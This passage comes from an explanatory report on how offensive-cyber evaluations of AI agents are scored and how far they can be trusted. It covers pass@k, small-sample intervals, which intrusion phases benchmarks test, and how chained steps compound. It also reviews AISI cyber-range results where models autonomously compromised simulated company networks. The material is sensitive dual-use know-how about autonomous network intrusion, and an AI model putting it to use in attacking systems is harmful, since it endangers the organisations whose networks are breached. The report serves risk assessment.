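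The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest completed 5%. No model had fully solved any of the challenges in preliminary tests, so ordinary scoring might well have given them all zero. The researchers excluded models above a price limit, so 35% was not the best the field could do.

A 35% checkpoint score measures partial progress, so it doesn't mean that a model has a 35% chance of success or has done a third of the difficult work. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, then tended to lose their way, repeat failed commands or start again. The checkpoints also follow one route, so an agent that found a different way in could lose credit, although the researchers didn't see this in the runs they checked by hand.

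The score also depends on the grader. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used one language model to summarise each log and another to award credit for checkpoints. The best pair of models agreed with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other. When a different model wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance.

Partial credit can reverse a ranking. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of whole tasks and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10.0%. When the researchers split the tasks into smaller questions, o1-preview scored higher, 46.8% to 43.9%. The whole-task figure is the relevant one for a claim that a model can complete an intrusion, while the partial figure is more useful as a warning that a model may be close to succeeding.

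### One attempt or the best of ten

Testers commonly report either a model's average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) or the share of tasks it solves at least once in several attempts (pass@10 for ten attempts). In 2024, o1 scored 34.5% on Cybench by pass@1 and 45.0% by pass@10, from the same 400 runs. One challenge that it solved once in ten tries counted as much toward the pass@10 score as another that it solved every time.

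If a model has probability *p* of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. If o1 had a 34.5% chance on every Cybench task, its pass@10 would be about 99%. Its actual pass@10 was 45.0%, because it solved some tasks nearly always and most of the others never. More attempts help only with tasks the model has some chance of solving, and the average score doesn't show how many of those there are.

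The better measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone studying a copy of a program at home can try a hundred times and keep the one success, so pass@10 or higher is reasonable. An intruder whose first mistake could alert a security team may get only one chance, so pass@1 is more appropriate.

Scores on the same benchmark can also cover different sets of tasks. Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench results on 37 of the 40 tasks, leaving out three that were difficult to run. An auditor should also check the arithmetic. The US and UK institutes' report gives o1's pass@10 on 13 apprentice-level tasks as 46% in one place and 36% in another. Six out of 13 is 46%, and no whole number out of 13 gives 36%, so 46% is probably right.

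### What ten or twelve runs can establish

Testers often run an agent only ten or twelve times on a cyber range. Reports on ranges have included results of 3 out of 10, 6 out of 10 and 12 out of 12, which are much less precise than they look.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

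These intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly with the probability of each possible count. For 3 out of 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would be that rare. For 12 out of 12, the lower limit is about 0.74, the value of *p* for which *p*^12 equals 0.025. Twelve straight successes therefore don't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. Raising the lower limit to 0.95 would take 72 straight successes.

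Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. Even if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise 37% of the time, given nine successes between them.

All of this treats the runs as independent attempts at the same task. A benchmark score is also meant to apply to other tasks, and repeating the same tasks doesn't add new ones to the sample. For o1, the US institute sensibly calculated the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, from the differences between the 40 tasks, and got 7.1 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent would have given 2.4 points, overstating the precision about threefold. Even the 7.1-point figure doesn't account for how much the score might change with a different scaffold.

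The problem is worst when all the runs use a single cyber range. Twelve successes there are good evidence that the agent can usually take over that network, but they don't show how much its success varies between networks. The agent might fail every time on another company's network that has one fewer forgotten password. If the claim is about networks in general, 12 out of 12 on one range counts as only 1 out of 1, for which the exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the designers picked their network at random from all the networks in question. On the same assumption, success on a second network would raise the lower limit to 16%, while further runs on the first would not raise it at all.

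## Which phases of an intrusion the tests cover and omit

Even if a model earns its score without cheating, and over enough runs to make the figure precise, the tasks may involve only a few of the things an intruder does. An auditor can check for this by comparing the tasks with either of two lists of attack phases that security teams already use.

### Two lists of what intruders do

The older list is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use its seven stages to organise Google DeepMind's approach to testing models. An attacker who wants the manufacturer's customer records might go through them like this:

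- **Reconnaissance:** find out which systems and employees the firm has.
- **Weaponisation:** build the malicious file or attack code.
- **Delivery:** get it to the target, perhaps by email.
- **Exploitation:** trigger a flaw so that the code runs.
- **Installation:** leave software behind that survives a restart.
- **Command and control:** open a channel for sending instructions to the infected machine.
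- **Actions on objectives:** find the customer records and copy them.

The kill chain divides the run-up to entry into several stages but has no separate stage for moving between machines inside the network. ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods seen in real attacks, covers activity inside the network in more detail. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue and sorts the methods under 15 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals.

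| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack |
| Resource Development | Set up the resources the attack will need |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and look like normal activity |
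| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather the data that matters to the goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
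| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

The tactics have no fixed order, and an intruder may skip some and return to others many times. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so earlier papers use the old name. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 kept the 15 tactics and added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

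### What each kind of test covers

The next table shows which of an intruder's main activities each of four kinds of test covers. It lists the ways of getting in separately because a test of entry through a software flaw provides no evidence about entry through a person. "Covered" means that tasks in that kind of test normally require the activity. "Partly" means that only some tasks require it, or that they require a simplified version.

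| Activity | Jeopardy CTF | Known-vulnerability benchmark | Multi-host range | Attack-defence contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and researching a target | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Entering through a software flaw | Partly | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Deceiving people | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Using guessed or stolen credentials | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
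| Taking control of a machine | Partly | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Moving between machines | Absent | Absent | Covered | Partly |
| Keeping access | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Staying hidden | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Running command infrastructure | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Removing data or causing damage | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |

Most of these marks follow the task descriptions in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which includes jeopardy challenges, ranges and attack-defence contests. In a known-vulnerability benchmark, the agent is given a public flaw and has to produce a working attack. ExploitGym, for example, starts from an input that triggers a flaw, and the agent has to turn it into an exploit. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) counts 898 such cases in ExploitGym.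 Known-vulnerability benchmarks get a "partly" for damage because CVE-Bench's scoring program accepted a crashed server as a success. Several of the "partly" marks for ranges come from DeepMind's challenges and MITRE's OCCULT, both described below, and an ordinary range may well lack the activities those marks cover.

A category's name is a poor guide to the tasks in it, so an auditor should read the task list. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe their ranges as requiring movement across interconnected systems, but they don't include such movement among the techniques they list for the ten ranges. It does appear in two of their ten attack-defence tasks.

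### How breaches begin and proceed

In all four kinds of test, someone else has already picked the target, so the agent does not have to find a victim that is both worth attacking and possible to attack. But the agent also loses an advantage that criminals have, because they can search hundreds of firms and attack one that has not updated its server.

Exploiting software flaws, which the tests cover best, is also the most common way into a network. According to *M-Trends 2026*, exploits accounted for 32% of initial entries in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and were the most common route for the sixth year running. The 32% covers only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into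 giving access, came second at 11%. SecurityWeek also reports 10% for prior compromise, 9% for stolen credentials and 6% for email phishing.

About two thirds of intruders therefore got in without exploiting a flaw, though some of the prior compromises may have begun with one. Mandiant's cases also include only targeted attacks that its consultants investigated, so they leave out attacks that failed and most victims too small to hire such a firm.

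Deceiving people accounts for at least 17% of those entries, and none of the four kinds of test includes it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested it separately by having models attempt simulated spear-phishing (deceiving one particular person), with another language model judging how well they did. GPT-4 Turbo did better than Llama 3 405B. A model's judgment of an attempt on a simulated victim is weak evidence of how a real employee would respond, especially on the telephone.

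Credentials appear in cyber ranges, usually as a weak password to guess or one that the agent can reuse on another machine. These passwords work because the designers put them there, but an intruder with a list of stolen passwords has to find out which accounts still exist and what they give access to.

The phases after entry usually last much longer than any test. Mandiant's median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before the victim finds out, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage it was 122 days. Matches in CAIBench last 20 minutes. An agent that needs only 20 minutes of access has no reason to prepare for a restart, a changed password or an analyst reading last week's logs. *StealthBench* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks for measuring whether agents achieve the goal but not how stealthily they do it.

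Tests also give little attention to command infrastructure, because they normally connect the agent straight to its target. An intruder needs their own servers and a channel that still works after the victim blocks one of them. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) name two critical steps missing from current benchmarks: command and control, and exploit chaining, in which one successful attack opens the way to the next.

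A CTF ends when the agent prints a short string. In a real intrusion, an attacker stealing a manufacturer's records would have to find them, copy what might be a large database, and get it past any monitoring of outgoing traffic.

An agent doesn't need all of these abilities to do harm, because criminals already divide the work, with one group breaking in and passing the access to another. SecurityWeek reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's researchers attribute the drop to closer cooperation and, in many cases, to automation, with the first group delivering the second group's malware directly. A model that can't break in by itself could still be useful to a group that buys access. A range that gives the agent a foothold at the start is a reasonably fair test of that use, but it can't show that an agent can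 break into a company from outside.

The gaps in the table show where evidence is missing, and models may be good at those activities. Some, such as writing a plausible email, could be easier than an expert CTF.

### The phases that cost attackers most

To decide which phases to test first, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the ones that require the most resources from attackers. They reasoned that AI would do the most damage by greatly reducing the resources those phases require.

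The paper bases its choice of attack types on records of real breaches and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had catalogued from over 20 countries. Most of the examples it gives of these attempts are requests for help with one task, such as researching a target's staff, inventing company profiles or finding sensitive documents in a large store. It selects seven attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, zero-day attacks, and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Selecting attacks that are likely to benefit from AI makes the set useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a fair sample of attacks. Several of the seven are single techniques, although the paper calls them attack chains.

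Ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take if a Google expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
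|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These figures are rough because one attack, SolarWinds, raises the share for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%, and because a single expert made the original estimate for six of the 13 attacks.

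This result supports CTF scores as evidence more than the coverage table does. Building attack code is part of weaponisation, so exploit benchmarks and the harder CTFs test some of what these attackers spent most on. Ordinary criminals who download existing code avoid much of that cost, so a model's skill at writing exploits matters less to them. Reconnaissance is the next most expensive phase, and the tests barely cover it. Failure in a low-cost phase can also stop an attack. Installation accounted for only 3% of the cost, but an intruder who skips it may lose access to the network when the compromised laptop restarts.

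Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that testers had concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. Their own benchmark had 50 unpublished challenges, some of which required evading detection or working through a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 when allowed 30 commands per challenge. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities.

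They read this as a sign that models have significant potential in the neglected phases. The 40% score on evasion supports that, but the 11% on reconnaissance gives it little support. They also suggest that the evasion tasks may have been easier for the model because they needed fewer long runs of perfect syntax. Models have since become far better at exploitation, so the order of the four scores is out of date. But this model was much better at evasion than at exploitation, so a tester who had measured only its exploitation would have underestimated it.

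### Tests built from ATT&CK

Other researchers have built their tests from ATT&CK so they can report a result for each phase. An early example is the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) from 2024, which has 15 challenges matched to the catalogue. GPT-4o had the best result, 73%, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

MITRE began its own project, OCCULT, in the spring of 2024. Marissa Dotter, a lead AI engineer there, told Infosecurity Magazine in 2025 that most cyber benchmarks had been one-off tests or had focused on a single kind of task. OCCULT includes multiple-choice questions about attackers' tactics, but its more ambitious part puts a model in a simulated network whose command line is meant to be indistinguishable from a real one. The team records the model's commands, tools and reasoning, along with what happens on the network. Unlike a CTF flag,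 these records let the team judge how well the model steals credentials or moves between machines, and how visible it is while doing so.

Testing a model's advice takes much less work than testing whether it can carry out an attack. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) uses 100 requests for help with techniques from eight tactics, including persistence and command and control, and a program checks each answer for the right strings. The requests cover phases that CTFs omit, but they measure what a model can tell a human attacker, not whether an agent could carry out the advice.

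*SecRespond* (2026) describes a benchmark from the security company Wiz that covers the full attack lifecycle in five categories. Doing well in all five shows that an agent has a wide range of skills, but does not necessarily show that it can use them one after another in a single intrusion.

### Why skill at single phases doesn't add up to a chain

A test of a single phase gives the agent what it would otherwise have to obtain in earlier phases. To test movement between machines, for example, the designers supply a working password and a machine that accepts it. In a real intrusion, the agent must first notice that password among thousands of files, copy it correctly and realise that it is worth trying. A mistake at step 4 can also make step 20 fail. For this reason, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) records how often agents retry a step and how often they move on prematurely.

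Even if nothing gets lost between steps, a small chance of failure at each step can make the whole intrusion likely to fail. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 independent steps and the agent gets one attempt at each. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the whole chain with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 97% per step, that probability is about twice as high, at 38%.

The agent would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step to complete the chain nine times out of ten. Few benchmarks can distinguish 97% from 99.7%, because the difference is about three failures in a hundred attempts, and faulty tasks can easily cause that many. A saturated test may therefore fail to show the improvements that matter most for long attacks.

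The 19% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In every row below, the agent still succeeds on its first attempt at a step 95% of the time, averaged over all networks.

| What happens | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| One attempt per step, all independent | 19% |
| A second independent attempt at any failed step | 92% |
| A second attempt, but half the failures are permanent | 44% |
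| Two complete routes with no steps in common | 35% |
| 99% per step on half the networks, 91% on the other half | 39% |
| All failures fall on the same 5% of networks | 95% |

Retries help most when failures are bad luck, such as a mistyped command. With a second attempt, the agent fails a step only if it fails twice, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But an agent that doesn't know how to do something will usually fail again. If half of the failures are of this kind, the agent gets stuck on 2.5% of steps, and even unlimited retries leave its overall success rate at 44%. On a defended network, each retry also gives someone another chance to notice the intrusion.

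A company network may have several routes to the same database, so an agent that fails on one can try another. A challenge with a single planted path doesn't allow this, so in that respect it can be harder than a real intrusion.

Failures can also share a cause. An agent might be good with the systems one company uses and bad with another's, so its failures cluster on certain networks. It then completes the chain more often than it would if failures were independent, because more of its failures fall in attempts that had already failed at another step. In the extreme case, the agent takes control of 95% of networks and fails completely on the rest. Clustering also makes the average less useful to any particular company. In the row with two kinds of network, the agent takes control of 72% of the easier ones and only 5% of the harder ones.

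The true success rate for the whole chain could also be below 19%. Over 32 steps, a 5% failure rate averages 1.6 failures per attempt. If every attempt contained one or two of those failures, none would succeed. The per-step scores are therefore compatible with a whole-chain success rate anywhere from 0% to 95%, and testers can narrow that down only by having agents run whole chains. Agents had done so on AISI's cyber ranges by December 2026, and those results are better evidence than any calculation from per-step scores.

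### CAIBench's drop from isolated to multi-step tasks

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report in their summary of CAIBench that models reach about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is not a direct measurement of how much performance drops when models have to chain steps together.

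Models answered 70% of the quiz questions correctly and won 20–40% of the attack-defence matches. Of the matches between models, 40–50% ended in a tie. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so two flawless teams might tie every match and each score 0%.

Comparing CTF challenges with ranges is closer to what an auditor wants. Four models have scores on both:

| Model | Basic CTFs | Cybench | Ranges |
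|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 67% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 46% | 50% |

Three of the four models did worse on the ranges than on basic CTFs, but all four did better on the ranges than on Cybench. The size and direction of the change therefore depend on which isolated tasks serve as the baseline, and a task's difficulty can evidently matter more than whether it has several steps. The models also used a simpler agent on the CTFs, whereas the agent they used on the ranges was built for attacking. There were only ten ranges, so GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 may amount to a single range.

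Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias0 and alias1, so they have an interest in how the models compare. It is less clear that they would gain from exaggerating the drop, since it also appears in their own models' results.

To measure how much an agent's performance drops when it must chain the steps of an intrusion, testers would have to try it on each step separately and then on the whole intrusion, with the same scaffold and budget. CAIBench changed the tasks, the agent and the scoring together, so its results don't isolate the effect of chaining.

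## How closely cyber ranges resemble company networks

Few organisations will let an experimental agent attack their own network, so most evidence about whole intrusions comes from cyber ranges. The strength of a range result as evidence about real companies depends on the range's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches a real network in the respects that affect an attack. A range can be easier than a real network in some respects and harder in others, so a single label such as "realistic" or "artificial" is not very informative.

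AISI first adapted public CTFs for its own tests. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore started building its own networks, with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. When a model first solved an AISI range, in April 2026, that range did not yet have the defensive tools.

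### How engineers build a range

Engineers can imitate the manufacturer with 400 employees without using 400 laptops, because one powerful server can run dozens of virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. Virtual routers and firewalls divide these machines into zones, perhaps one for the offices, one for the administrators and one for the factory.

Most of the machines join a Windows domain, a group of computers and accounts with one central directory. Servers called domain controllers run the directory, check passwords and manage access, so an intruder who controls them usually controls every Windows machine in the domain. Some companies split their network into several forests, each with its own directory and administrators, so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others.

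The engineers add the services an attacker would expect, such as web, file and database servers, and fill them with invented staff and documents. They choose a starting point, often a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. They also need an objective that a program can check, such as a particular database record. Finally, they save a copy of every machine. Unlike a real company, they can restore these copies after each run so that the next agent gets exactly the same network.

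*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a cyber range modelled on a technology company, with 30 machines in four sections. Its weaknesses include default passwords on network equipment, passwords reused across services, and a setting that makes the domain controller store passwords in a recoverable form. In the better of two sessions, with nobody defending the network, Claude Opus 4.6 took 4 hours and 11 minutes to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. It apparently never found the other 17, so a range with many machines doesn't necessarily require an attacker to deal with a large network.

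That range also imitates a company that someone has already broken into and left malware in. This is common in military exercises, where the players practise dealing with a breach in progress, but the first intruder in a real network won't find tools left by an earlier one.

### Where a range is easier and where it is harder

The table lists the usual differences between cyber ranges and company networks, and how each probably affects the attacker's task. The judgments in the last column come from reasoning about what an attacker gains or loses, not from measurement.

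| Property | Usual gap | Compared with a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Far fewer machines and accounts | Mostly easier, because there is less to search |
| Mix of systems | Few printers, phones or specialist devices | Either: less to learn, but fewer neglected devices |
| Cloud services | Few or none | Either: different targets and different protections |
| Patch level | Frozen when the engineers built the range | Easier than a firm that updates promptly, harder than one that doesn't |
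| Configuration errors | Few, apart from planted ones | Harder |
| User activity | Little or none | Mostly harder, because there is nobody to deceive and fewer active logins to steal |
| Legacy clutter | Little or none | Mostly harder, though there are also fewer false trails |
| Planted path | At least one working route | Easier |
| Start point | Inside the network | Easier |

Counting the differences between a range and a company network doesn't show which is harder to break into, because an attacker needs only one route. A single forgotten server with an old password can let an attacker into an otherwise well-secured network. A range without any such server may therefore be harder to break into than a typical company's network, even if it is smaller and simpler in every other way.

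A planted attack path makes a cyber range much easier to attack. It guarantees that a solution exists, so a stuck agent has good reason to keep trying, whereas a real intruder may be looking for a path that isn't there. Designers also tend to leave clues along the path. Most unusual files in a small range are there for a reason, while most in a company network are of no use to an intruder.

Some of these gaps could be closed with more money and effort. The US laboratory NLR reports that ARIES, its cyber range for energy systems, combines simulation with hardware on the scale of a power grid and connects to the infrastructure of real cloud providers (*Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range*). Adding such hardware or cloud connections makes a range more expensive and harder to restore between runs, which is presumably one reason AI testers have mostly done without them.

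### The Last Ones

The first AISI range that a model completed was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The planted attack path has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. The agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

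In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten runs each are too few to rank these models, but they show that models could sometimes complete a long chain of steps.

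In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had network access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. The result is direct evidence that the model can take over a weak network, but not a hardened one.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. It has only seven steps but was harder than The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the version that solved The Last Ones six times in ten solved Cooling Tower three times in ten. The number of steps is a poor measure of a range's difficulty, partly because designers decide what counts as a step.

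AISI also warned that the April failure doesn't necessarily show a weakness in industrial hacking, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network and had little chance to attack the industrial equipment.

An attack on a factory usually involves the office network, so including one in a test range is good design. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) bases its test network on published studies of such attacks. The intruder gets in by spear-phishing, uses stolen credentials to reach a gateway machine between the offices and the plant, and then disrupts an industrial process. A pass-or-fail score for the whole sequence is reasonable evidence about the threat to a factory, but an auditor assessing a model's industrial skill needs results for each stage.

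### Zero Energy

With both ranges solved, AISI needed a harder one. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. SpecterOps (2026) advertises its ranges as much larger and more complex than CTFs. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the details of Zero Energy do show a considerable change from The Last Ones.

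The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Windows forests, for corporate, management and research systems. According to Help Net Security, its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no account on the company's systems. To succeed, it has to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that Windows sometimes accepts in place of the password itself.

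AISI planted no attack path and gave the agents only the objective. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet, the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the objective. This account is third-hand, and reviewing a design is different from attacking it for two days. But if it is accurate, the models at least did not simply follow a route that the experts had carelessly overlooked.

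AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* both take their titles from the fastest run. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median, so the median is a better basis for planning a response.

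AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Those ranges may not have required it, since an agent can get through a planted path by recognising weaknesses it already knows.

The result surprised the people who built the range. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, Engadget reports. The institute had been raising its forecasts all year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but progress still exceeded them. Expert opinions of a range's difficulty, including those of its designers, are evidently not a reliable guide to how soon a model will solve it.

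The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is perhaps the most reliable part of the result, because all three models attacked the same network. If the range was too easy, it was too easy for all of them. As with ImageNet, the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the success rates. Infosecurity Magazine also describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but Mythos Preview's result comes from a different range, and AISI has not yet published results on Zero Energy for any other developer's models.

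### How much the caveats matter

The most serious caveat is that the agents could skip the first stage of the intrusion. AISI had intended them to start outside the company's internal network and first take over some externally reachable machines. An error in the range's router let them make their connections appear to come from inside, so they could reach the protected services and domain controllers immediately. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

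Real routers have errors too, and an intruder would exploit them, so the models' use of one is fair evidence of skill. It doesn't support a stronger claim about companies, because a correctly configured router would have been another obstacle, and nobody knows how often the models would have got past it. Professional testers often deliberately start from inside the network, assuming that an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment. Zero Energy is good evidence about what happens after an intruder is inside, but it provides very little evidence about getting in from the internet.

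AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps certain login secrets in a protected area, so that an intruder who controls a machine can't simply read them. Recent business versions of Windows turn it on by default on suitable computers. It doesn't protect the directory database on a domain controller, so it might not have stopped the last step, but it could have blocked or slowed earlier ones. The size of this effect can't be known without a second set of runs with the protection on.

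The range's machines lacked security updates released from September onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A company that updates promptly would have had about two months of updates that the range lacked. This difference matters if an attack relied on a flaw that those updates fixed, but much less if the target company is itself several months behind.

Zero Energy had no cloud services, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. If a cloud provider manages a company's accounts, an intruder faces different login systems, different records of their activity and a provider with its own security team. They may also find mistakes that don't exist in a traditional network. The result is therefore less relevant to such a company, and it is unclear whether the models would do better or worse there.

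The lack of real users and old equipment, however, probably made the range harder than a company network. Nobody had left a spreadsheet of passwords on a shared drive, and no department had kept an outdated server running because an important program needed it. The models also had no internet access, which a criminal would have. AISI regards the results as a minimum and says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

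The range had automated endpoint protection, but no security team watched for the attack or responded to it, so the models could work undisturbed for 15 hours, or for more than 40. For a well-monitored network, this difference could easily matter more than all the others combined.

The objective was also narrow. An administrator's password hash gives an intruder great power over the research domain, but a thief would still have to find and extract the valuable files. The Last Ones, a much easier range overall, did include stealing data.

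OpenAI's safeguards were also off. Safeguards affect who can use the ability, but not whether the model has it. A member of the public who tried the same thing with the ordinary product would face refusals and monitoring.

### The NCSC's case that real networks are weaker

Peter Haigh gave the main argument for still taking the result seriously, which is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

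The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 supports his description of those practices. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne blamed years of postponed maintenance and a failure to put basic protections in place. Energy companies and other critical sectors still run old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet.

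If a model can take over a carefully configured network from the inside, it can probably take over a carelessly configured one of similar size and type, because most configuration mistakes make a network easier to attack. This inference doesn't extend to large networks or cloud services, which Zero Energy did not test. The claim that a model could take over "some share" of company networks is also very weak, since one network in a hundred would satisfy it.

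The argument also concerns what happens after entry. In the same NCSC report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service. The router error let the models skip these obstacles. Weak defences at the point of entry may well make real companies easier to enter than Zero Energy's designers intended their range to be, but showing that would require other evidence.

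Zero Energy therefore supports the third claim on the ladder, that a model can take over a hardened network, but only for small traditional Windows networks that the agent can already reach from the inside. All the runs used one network, so the results can't show how much success would vary between companies.

### Simulated employees and traffic

No range has real employees at work, but engineers can simulate them. GHOSTS, an open-source framework from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, runs a program on each virtual machine to simulate a user. The program visits websites, writes documents, sends emails and types commands on a timetable. It uses ordinary applications, so it leaves the same sorts of files, logs and network traffic as a person would.

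Engineers can also record traffic on a real network and replay it in the range. This is simpler and gives realistic volumes and patterns, but the recording doesn't react to changes in the range. If an agent shuts down the mail server, the replayed traffic still shows employees sending emails through it.

Simulated employees give an attacker more to exploit, because accounts in regular use leave behind active sessions and stored credentials that accounts existing only in the directory don't. Their activity also makes a defender's job more realistic, because the attack no longer accounts for almost everything in the logs.

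Cyber ranges are much less useful for testing deception. Engineers can program a simulated employee to open one suspicious attachment in ten, but then they have set the success rate themselves, so the test can't measure how persuasive the agent's emails are.

### Measuring fidelity

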